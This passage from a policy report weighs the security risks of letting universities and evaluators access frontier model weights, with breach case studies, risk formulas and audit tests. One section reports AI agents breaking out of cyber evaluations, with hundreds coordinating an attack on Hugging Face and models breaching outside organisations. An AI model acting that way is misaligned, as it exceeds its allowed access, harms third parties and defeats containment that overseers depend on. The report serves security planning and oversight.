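This resembles the university cases closely. A forgotten account let the intruders in, and the email they found there helped them go further.

Microsoft had an even worse failure earlier in 2023. Hackers linked to China obtained one of its signing keys, used it to forge proof of a login, and read email at about two dozen organisations, including US government departments. A US government review board later concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Many universities use Microsoft's email, so their security depends partly on Microsoft's.

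Neither case shows that hackers could have taken model weights, because a company can keep office email well separated from the computers that run its models, as OpenAI apparently did in 2023. But both cases show that large companies leave the same kinds of security gaps that an assessor looks for on a campus.

Carelessness can also expose material that a hacker would otherwise have to steal. In March 2026 Anthropic left draft material about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search, and a few days later it accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the same year, treats the company's recent mistakes as proof of a low baseline of security. That goes a little far, because staff who publish the wrong file may work under quite different rules from staff who guard the model weights.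 Still, an assessor would want an explanation for two such mistakes in one month, just as they would at a university.

### Breaches through suppliers

Laboratories rely on other companies for software, training data and testing, and a thief may find one of these companies easier to break into than the laboratory itself. Under RAND's SL3, suppliers should be as secure as the organisation they serve.

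In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker took users' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said that no passwords, access keys or conversations were stolen, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The loss was minor, but a list of people who build on OpenAI's models is useful to someone writing phishing emails.

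In spring 2026 Mercor, which finds experts to produce training data for several laboratories, confirmed a breach. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that many AI developers use. The breach at this one supplier put information from several competing laboratories at risk, much as a break-in at an evaluator like METR could.

The case closest to outside research came in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. They had reached it partly through the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment.

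Nobody has suggested that these users worked for a state. They gained use of the model but not its weights, which is also what someone would get by stealing a researcher's login. People who want to restrict outside access can point out that the weak spot was a third party. Those who favour access can reply that the laboratory had already opened the model to a contractor, so universities were not the only outsiders who posed a risk.

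Competitors may not need a supplier to copy a model's capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill its models. Anthropic put the total at about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

### The Linwei Ding case

An employee committed the best documented theft from an AI laboratory. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems behind its AI supercomputers. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a specialised network card.

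The number of files varies between accounts because the charges grew. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. No account of the case mentions model weights. But plans for the computers that train models are hard to obtain elsewhere, and METR would put such information in its most sensitive category.

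According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google's monitoring did not catch this at the time. Limits on the speed of outgoing data would not have helped, because uploading 2,000 pages can take only seconds.

While copying the files, he was also looking for other work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer. He travelled to China in late 2022 and began joining investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about his ties to either company. While he was in China, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it seem he was at the office.

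According to the indictment, Google noticed some newer uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding. He said that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Less than two weeks before resigning that month, he downloaded the earlier material to his own computer. Google searched his past activity only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors as the head of Zhisuan. It then found the first uploads, some 19 months after they began. UNC6508 stayed active at its medical research university for 26 months, so Google and the university differed less in detection time than in resources.

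A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The jury took three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade secret convictions stand. The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found the evidence insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

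On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement.

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan,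 according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry rejects the whole accusation.

So far, the courts have found theft for private gain and no proven espionage. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but he did so after copying the files, and the judge looked at what he knew and intended while he was copying them.

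At sentencing Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his earlier August ruling, which used the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Either description should worry a laboratory. If the theft was feeble, a careless employee was still able to take trade secrets from one of the world's richest technology companies for about a year.

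The checks suggested for a university group would have suited Ding's case quite well. Questions about outside posts would have forced him to disclose two companies or lie about them, and comparing door records with his travel might have exposed the badge trick. A rule against foreign visitors would have missed him, because he had lived in the United States since 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021. Google, as a single employer, had the power to make all these checks, but it was late to discover what he had done.

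### When models under test got out

In 2026 laboratories also had trouble keeping their own models inside test environments. These incidents are relevant because a test environment, like a secure enclave, is supposed to control what leaves it. No spy was involved, and nobody is known to have stolen a model.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a cyber evaluation that the company was running. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Responsibility can be harder to assign in such cases because laboratories also hire outside firms to build and run tests. The company that supplies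 the model has good reason to check that it cannot reach outside systems, whoever sets up the network.

These incidents give assessors reason to ask laboratories whether anyone has tried to send data out of the closed environment, and what happened. Assessors can ask universities the same question, and a diagram marked "isolated" is not enough to answer it. The incidents don't show that the weights could have left, because the agents acted from machines where they could run commands, and the model files may be on other systems with stricter limits.

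### No confirmed theft of weights, but two leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft from a leading laboratory seems to have become public since.

This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they know about never become public.

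RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first is Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The second is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

In both cases, the weights leaked after the developer gave copies to people outside the company. Neither leak looks like the work of a spy, and neither company had limited access to a few vetted people under strict rules. But these are the clearest known cases of weights leaking, and they are a better argument against a hosted copy than any of the university break-ins.

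### Laboratory, university and nonprofit compared

| Check | Laboratory | University | Nonprofit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief would find | Weights of all its models, training methods, plans | Logins, transcripts and notes; weights only with a hosted copy | Logins and transcripts, sometimes from several laboratories |
| Known network intrusions | OpenAI's messages in 2023; Microsoft's email in 2023 and 2024 | Several state campaigns, one lasting over two years | METR's two incidents in 2026, apparently criminal |
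| Control of staff computers | No public figures | A fifth of British universities admit only their own devices | METR admits mostly approved devices; no public figures for the rest |
| Shared computing | Company or rented data centres; internal layout not public | Often a cluster shared with other departments | Usually rented cloud servers |
| People with access | Numbers not public | Depends on the group; high turnover | METR had about 30 staff in 2025 |
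| Insider theft of AI secrets | Ding, convicted in 2026 | No confirmed public case | No confirmed public case |
| Outside check against state-level attack | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Confirmed theft of a leading model's weights | None public | None public, with little to steal | None public, with little to steal |

Several of the gaps are in the laboratory's column, so it would be unwise to conclude from the table that laboratories are better protected, though they may well protect the weights themselves better. The last column relies heavily on METR, which may be more careful than a typical evaluator.

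The row on insiders also needs to be read with care, because a theft from a university may be less likely to come to light than one from Google. Google had AI secrets worth stealing, the money and staff to investigate a theft, and prosecutors willing to take the case. If a student copied a folder of transcripts, a university group might never find out, and the police might not be interested if it did.

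### Whether an outside institution adds to the risk

People who want wider access can fairly argue that a laboratory that rejects a university because a foreign intelligence service might get in is applying a standard that the laboratory itself would fail. An employee copied Google's secrets for about a year, a hacker read OpenAI's internal discussions, and strangers used an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop a sophisticated insider.

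Security staff have a good objection to comparing universities with laboratories. Giving a university a copy of the weights gives spies a second target without making the laboratory any harder to break into. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways weights can be stolen, and warns that they can defeat an otherwise thoroughly protected system.

Suppose that the chance of theft from the laboratory over some period is *L*, and from the host institution *H*. If the two are independent, the chance that a thief succeeds in at least one place is

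*L* + (1 − *L*) × *H*.

The second part is the risk that the host institution adds. With an invented *H* of 10 per cent, the university adds 5 percentage points if the laboratory's security is so poor that *L* is 50 per cent. If the laboratory has reduced *L* to 5 per cent, the university adds 9.5 points and nearly triples the total. Outside access therefore adds less risk when the laboratory itself is weak, but it always adds some, and it adds more as the laboratory's own security improves.

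The two chances are probably not independent. An intruder might use a university researcher's email to trick someone at the laboratory, so even a university that holds no weights can raise *L*. But an intelligence service that already has a recruit inside the laboratory may not bother with the university, which would make the added risk smaller than the formula gives.

The comparison also depends on which loss *H* refers to. For a hosted copy, *H* is the chance of losing the complete file. With remote access, *H* could be close to zero for the weights but still substantial for transcripts and notes on the model's weaknesses.

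A host institution could have one advantage over a laboratory. A laboratory that sells access to a model must keep it running on machines that customers can reach over the internet, and RAND considers this one of the main obstacles to isolating the weights. A research group has no customers, so it could in principle keep its copy on a network with no outside connection, though few university clusters now offer one.

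## How to choose an access arrangement and verify it

To steal a model through a university, spies have to get into the university and then get from there to the weights. Campus security mostly determines how likely they are to get in, and the access arrangement mostly determines how far they get afterwards. A laboratory can change the access arrangement much faster than a university can rebuild its network. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance of each step separately.

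### Adding up the risk

Let *b* be the yearly chance that someone steals the weights directly from the laboratory. Let *h* be the yearly chance that a state-sponsored actor gets into the host institution, and *r* the chance that such an entry leads to the weights. The yearly chance of a theft through the host is then *h* × *r*. As in the comparison with laboratories, if the two routes are independent, outside access adds

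(1 − *b*) × *h* × *r*

to the yearly chance of a theft. The host is the weaker link when *h* × *r* is greater than *b*.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that *b* is 5 per cent and *h* is 20 per cent. If the university keeps a hosted copy on its ordinary cluster, perhaps half of all entries lead to the weights, so *r* is 50 per cent and access adds

0.95 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.095,

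or 9.5 percentage points. With remote access *r* might be 1 per cent, and access adds 0.19 points. The host becomes the weaker link once *r* is above 25 per cent, because 20 per cent of 25 per cent is 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | *r* | Points added if *h* is 20% | Points added if *h* is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted copy on a shared cluster | 50% | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Hosted copy in a secure enclave | 10% | 1.9 | 0.38 |
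| Remote access | 1% | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Cutting *h* to 4 per cent or moving the copy into the enclave brings the hosted copy on the cluster down to 1.9 points. Moving it is usually more realistic, because that requires building one closed system instead of protecting tens of thousands of accounts.

A host can be the stronger link and still add a lot of risk. If *h* × *r* is 4 per cent, below the laboratory's 5 per cent, access still adds 3.8 points and brings the total to 8.8 per cent. Comparing *h* × *r* with *b* helps to judge whether a laboratory is treating a university fairly, but an assessor deciding on access needs the number of points added.

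A laboratory should also calculate the combined risk from all its outside partners. If five universities each host a copy and have a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing it, the chance that at least one loses its copy in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If the five universities have remote access instead, with a 0.2 per cent chance each, the combined chance is about 1 per cent.

An assessor who can't estimate *h* can still rank the arrangements, because *h* is the same for all of them at a given university. The assessor only needs to judge that an intruder on campus is many times more likely to reach the weights when they are kept there.

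### What the sum omits

The formula covers only the weights. A group with remote access still has transcripts and notes on the model's weaknesses, and an intruder may have an even chance of finding them. With *h* at 20 per cent, the yearly chance of losing these files is 10 per cent, which is no lower than the chance of losing the weights from a hosted copy. The assessor should calculate the risk to these files separately and ask the laboratory how much their loss would matter.

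The estimate also leaves out leaks by insiders. In both known leaks of leading models' weights, LLaMA and the Mistral model, the developer had given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. If there is a 2 per cent yearly chance (also an invented figure) that a member of the group leaks a hosted copy, the points added rise from 9.5 to 11.2. Remote access avoids this risk because members of the group have no file to leak.

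One state may also attack both the laboratory and the host, so thefts from them may not be independent. Suppose the yearly chance of theft stays at 5 per cent for the laboratory and 10 per cent for the host. If every year with a theft from the laboratory also had one from the host, access would add 5 percentage points. If the two never happened in the same year, it would add 10. The assumption of independence can change the added risk by a factor of about two, whereas the guess about *r* changes it by a factor of fifty.

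The chance that an intruder uses a researcher's email to attack the laboratory belongs in *r*, and may be most of it under remote access. If it raised *r* from 1 to 3 per cent, remote access would add 0.57 points.

Finally, the formula gives the chance of a loss but not its size. A model's weights are worth less to a spy once the laboratory has replaced the model with a much better one, so a laboratory that won't let its newest model off its premises may reasonably offer a hosted copy of an older one.

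### Which studies need the weights

If a group can't answer its research question with remote access, granting that access adds a small risk and no benefit, so the assessor also has to know what the research requires. Charnock and colleagues describe what evaluators can learn at each level of access.

With prompts alone, evaluators can discover dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards. Reading the model's chain of thought can help them tell whether it could not do a task or declined to. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and prompting has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Researchers who can see or change the model's internal states have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed.

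| Study | What the group needs | Whether a copy must leave the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the safeguards | Prompts, and filters that the group can switch on and off | No |
| Estimating how often the model would do something rare | Log-probabilities | No |
| Finding the most that the model could do in the wrong hands | Fine-tuning on the group's own examples | No, if the laboratory runs the training |
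| Looking for internal signs of deception | Activations and gradients | No, if the laboratory runs the group's analysis beside the model |
| Altering internal states to bring out hidden behaviour | Permission to change the model while it runs, and to choose what the fine-tuning rewards | No, but the work may have to be on-site |
| Repeating a result years later | The same version of the model, unchanged | No, if the laboratory keeps that version available |

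Charnock and colleagues point out that a laboratory can offer white-box tools on-site as well as through an interface. Their argument is about what laboratories could build, so a group still has to ask what a particular laboratory has built. They also accept that privacy-preserving tools, including secure enclaves, probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to run before anyone can rely on them at scale.

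Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as a high theft risk and prompting it as a medium one. They group activations and weights in one category, so an assessor can't tell from the rating how much the risk falls when a researcher gets the activations but not the weights.

The best argument for a hosted copy, given in the last row of the table, is that independent researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has withdrawn or changed without notice. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same version important for this reason. A laboratory can give the group most of this benefit by promising in the contract to keep a version available for, say, three years, although the group still has to trust the company whose model it is criticising.

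The level of access should also depend on the importance of the decision it informs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, and grey-box access for a release with a large jump in ability. They would consider white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. A group that wants white-box access to study a small update should have to explain why.

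### One university group and three arrangements

A hypothetical university group of eight people has a two-year grant to find out whether an unreleased model hides behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Its first project is to attack the model's safeguards with prompts, its second is to look for internal signs that the model is deceiving its user, and its third is to alter the model's internal states to see whether dangerous abilities reappear.

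With a hosted copy the group could do all three projects, change its software every day and repeat any experiment without asking. The laboratory could neither watch the model's use nor switch it off. The university or its funders would probably have to pay for the computing. A model with a trillion weights takes 32 processors to run, so at an invented price of $2 per processor per hour, a year costs

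32 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $561,000,

before anyone has built an enclave or paid its administrators.

Remote access would keep the weights at the laboratory and would be enough for the first project. It would also be enough for the second if the laboratory let the group run its analysis where the model runs and take away only the results. For the third, remote access would require tools that the laboratory may not want to build for eight people. The laboratory would run the processors, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards around outside access also take up its employees' time. The university would mainly need to supply managed laptops and security keys.

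On-site work would also keep most of the transcripts off campus, and it can give researchers access that no remote interface offers. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its assessors can receive earlier versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

This arrangement would give the group much less time for its research. If two of the eight could spend six weeks at the laboratory, the group would get 12 person-weeks there, compared with several hundred over the two years of the grant. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. The investigators might have needed the agents even with more time,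 but six days left them little time to check the agents' work.

The published agreements differ on who pays for on-site work. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing, devices and desks but pay no fee. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A university group would probably have to pay for salaries and travel from its grant.

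A sensible choice for this group would be remote access for the first two projects and a period of on-site work for the third. The group could develop its methods at home on an open-weight model, whose theft would harm nobody, and bring working software to the laboratory. A hosted copy would make sense only if the laboratory refused to provide the tools, the university had an enclave, and the laboratory could bear the loss of that model.

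### How arrangements decay

An assessor sees an access arrangement in its first week, when everybody is careful. Over the next two years, people find quicker ways to work, and each shortcut is usually reasonable at the time.

A student with a deadline copies the weights from the enclave to shared storage because jobs start faster there. In the invented example, this raises *r* from 10 to 50 per cent and the risk added from 1.9 to 9.5 points, while the paperwork still describes an enclave. A new postdoc uses a colleague's account during the three-week wait for their own. When the project ends, the group asks to keep its logins for a few weeks to answer a journal's reviewers, and nobody closes them afterwards.

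Other controls stop working without anyone taking a shortcut. The plan may require two people to approve every export, but one has left and the other now has both passwords. Alerts may go to a mailbox that nobody has opened for months. Safeguards for on-site work can weaken too, for example when a visitor starts taking the laboratory's laptop back to campus at weekends.

| Change | How it usually begins | Where an assessor can see it |
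|---|---|---|
| Files copied to shared storage | Someone wants faster jobs or needs to share a result | Large files outside the agreed folder, and in backups |
| Borrowed logins | A new member waits too long for approval | One account in two places at once, or in use during its owner's holiday |
| Access left open after a project | The group has a paper to revise | Accounts whose end date has moved more than once |
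| Controls that exist only on paper | The person responsible leaves | No record that the control has stopped anything in the past year |
| Wider use than the laboratory approved | A promising result suggests a second study | Queries or jobs that don't match the approved project |

Hurel and colleagues rate access that outlasts its purpose as a medium risk if the researcher can only prompt the model, and as a high risk if the researcher can change the model or reach the machines that run it. They want both sides to check access regularly. They also propose automatic expiry, which works better than a reminder because access ends even if everyone forgets. But expiry doesn't delete a copy of the weights that the group already has.

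The checks need to be regular because exceptions accumulate. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each month (an invented figure) that somebody makes an exception that stays in place. After two years, the chance that at least one such exception exists is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52 per cent. If someone finds and closes all the exceptions every three months, the chance never rises above about 9 per cent.

Groups also keep to the access rules better when approval is quick. A laboratory that approves new members within two days will see fewer borrowed logins than one that takes a month, even if the slower laboratory sends reminders about passwords.

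### Tests to repeat

The tests suggested for universities and nonprofits, such as the same-day removal and the weekend call, should be repeated during the project. A few other tests are designed to catch security controls that weaken over time.

To test a hosted copy, the assessor can put a dummy file of random numbers, the same size as the real weights, next to them. One tester tries to read the dummy from an ordinary cluster account, and another uses a researcher's login to try to send it to an outside address. The assessor then measures how many gigabytes left before someone stopped the transfer. The system administrators who watch for such transfers shouldn't know the test date in advance.

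The assessor should also search for stray copies of the real file. A program can calculate a short fingerprint of the weights, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of other files in storage and backups. This finds exact copies but misses any that someone has compressed or split, so the administrators should also list every file over, say, 50 gigabytes and have its owner explain it.

The assessor can find borrowed logins by comparing a month of login times with the group's travel and holidays. To find accounts that should have expired, the assessor can ask the last three people who left to try logging in. Both tests take an afternoon and need no special software.

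With remote access, the test also covers the laboratory's monitoring. By agreement with one senior person at the laboratory, a member of the group sends several thousand repetitive queries like those used for distillation. If nobody there asks about them within a few days, the group can't rely on the laboratory to notice a stolen login, which is one of the main advantages of remote access.

Finally, the assessor can pick one control from the security plan at random and ask when it last blocked something. An export rule that has blocked no files in a year may be switched off, or people may not have tried to break it. The assessor can check whether the rule works by trying to export a forbidden file.

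These tests are worth running every three months and whenever the group changes machines, adds members or gets deeper access. Transluce, for example, can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, and an assessor should treat each extension as a new arrangement.

A failed test is better evidence than a passed one. Controls that miss half of all attempts would still catch four in a row about one time in sixteen, so a year of quarterly passes doesn't prove much. At the end of the project, a laboratory can confirm for itself that it has closed a remote login. If the university hosted a copy of the weights, the laboratory gets a signed statement that the university has deleted them, but no test can prove that no copy remains elsewhere.

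### When to suspend access

The agreement should list the events that suspend access, so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident. It should also name the people at each institution who can order the suspension.

| Event | Hosted copy | Remote access or on-site work |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the weights outside the agreed storage | Disconnect the storage and trace every machine that has read the file | Suspend access while the laboratory finds out how the file left its servers |
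| An intruder gains administrator rights over the university's email or logins | Disconnect the machines until outside investigators have checked them | Cancel every credential and issue new ones on clean devices |
| A large transfer that nobody can explain | Block outgoing connections the same hour | Suspend the account that made it |
| Login or transfer records are missing | Suspend access until someone explains the gap | Continue if the laboratory's own records are complete |
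| Two people have used one login | Suspend both and replace the login | The same |
| The group hid an incident or reported it after the deadline | Suspend the whole group | The same |

The second event can start far from the research group, for instance on a survey server like the one UNC6508 used, so the university's central security team has to know that the agreement exists and whom to call.

Ordinary phishing emails and failed logins shouldn't lead to suspended access, since universities get them every day. If a member makes a single mistake, such as copying a file to the wrong folder, and reports it promptly, the response should be a fix and at most a short pause. Taking the project away from someone who admits a mistake would discourage others from reporting theirs.

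Suspension protects much less with a hosted copy, because a thief who already has the file keeps it. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for suspending hosted copies.

The group also needs protection against misuse of the rule, since a laboratory could claim a security problem just before the group publishes something embarrassing. The agreement should require the laboratory to state in writing which listed event has occurred, and let someone outside the dispute review the decision within days. Transluce can take disagreements with OpenAI to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A university should ask for a reviewer with no connection to the laboratory, because even a committee independent of the company's managers belongs to the same organisation.

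### Whether the group becomes an annex of the laboratory

Many academics would object to an arrangement in which the laboratory approves the group's members, supplies their laptops, records what they do and reads their papers before publication. They would argue that the group is in effect a branch of the company operating under the university's name, and that its research only appears independent to the public.

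Recent negotiations give the objection some support. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at a rival laboratory at the same time. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. But Reuters also saw a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

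These terms would be harder on a university than on a testing organisation. A professor may have one student whose work a rival laboratory funds and another who will soon apply for a job there. Doctoral students also have to publish, but Transluce has agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. A student under the same terms could spend a year on a chapter that nobody outside the laboratory is allowed to read.

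Most measures against theft, however, don't require control over publication. Managed laptops, expiring logins, export limits and dummy files protect the weights just as well if the group is free to publish its conclusions. Reporting that a model deceives its users doesn't help a spy steal it. The exceptions are narrow, such as a working attack on the safeguards, and for these a fixed delay of perhaps 90 days gives the laboratory time to repair the fault. If a laboratory asks for a veto over findings "for security", the university should ask what kind of theft the veto would prevent.

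Published agreements show that laboratories will accept less control. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's middle tier of evaluators will also be able to publish without approval, subject to similar redactions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A university group could ask for all these terms, but a small group has less bargaining power than METR and may have to negotiate through its university or jointly with other groups.

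Even under good terms, remote access or on-site work means the laboratory can see the group's tests before the results are public. It could then train its next model to pass them, perhaps without intending to. To reduce this risk, the group can hold back some test questions until the end, and the agreement can let only the laboratory's security staff see the query records. Neither protects the tests as well as running them in private on a hosted copy.

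Money can have a similar effect. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A group that needs one company's models and free computing for every project depends on that company, even if nobody has edited its papers. The professor can reduce this dependence by keeping some members out of the agreement. Those members could work on open-weight models, publish whatever they like and continue their research if the laboratory ended the access.
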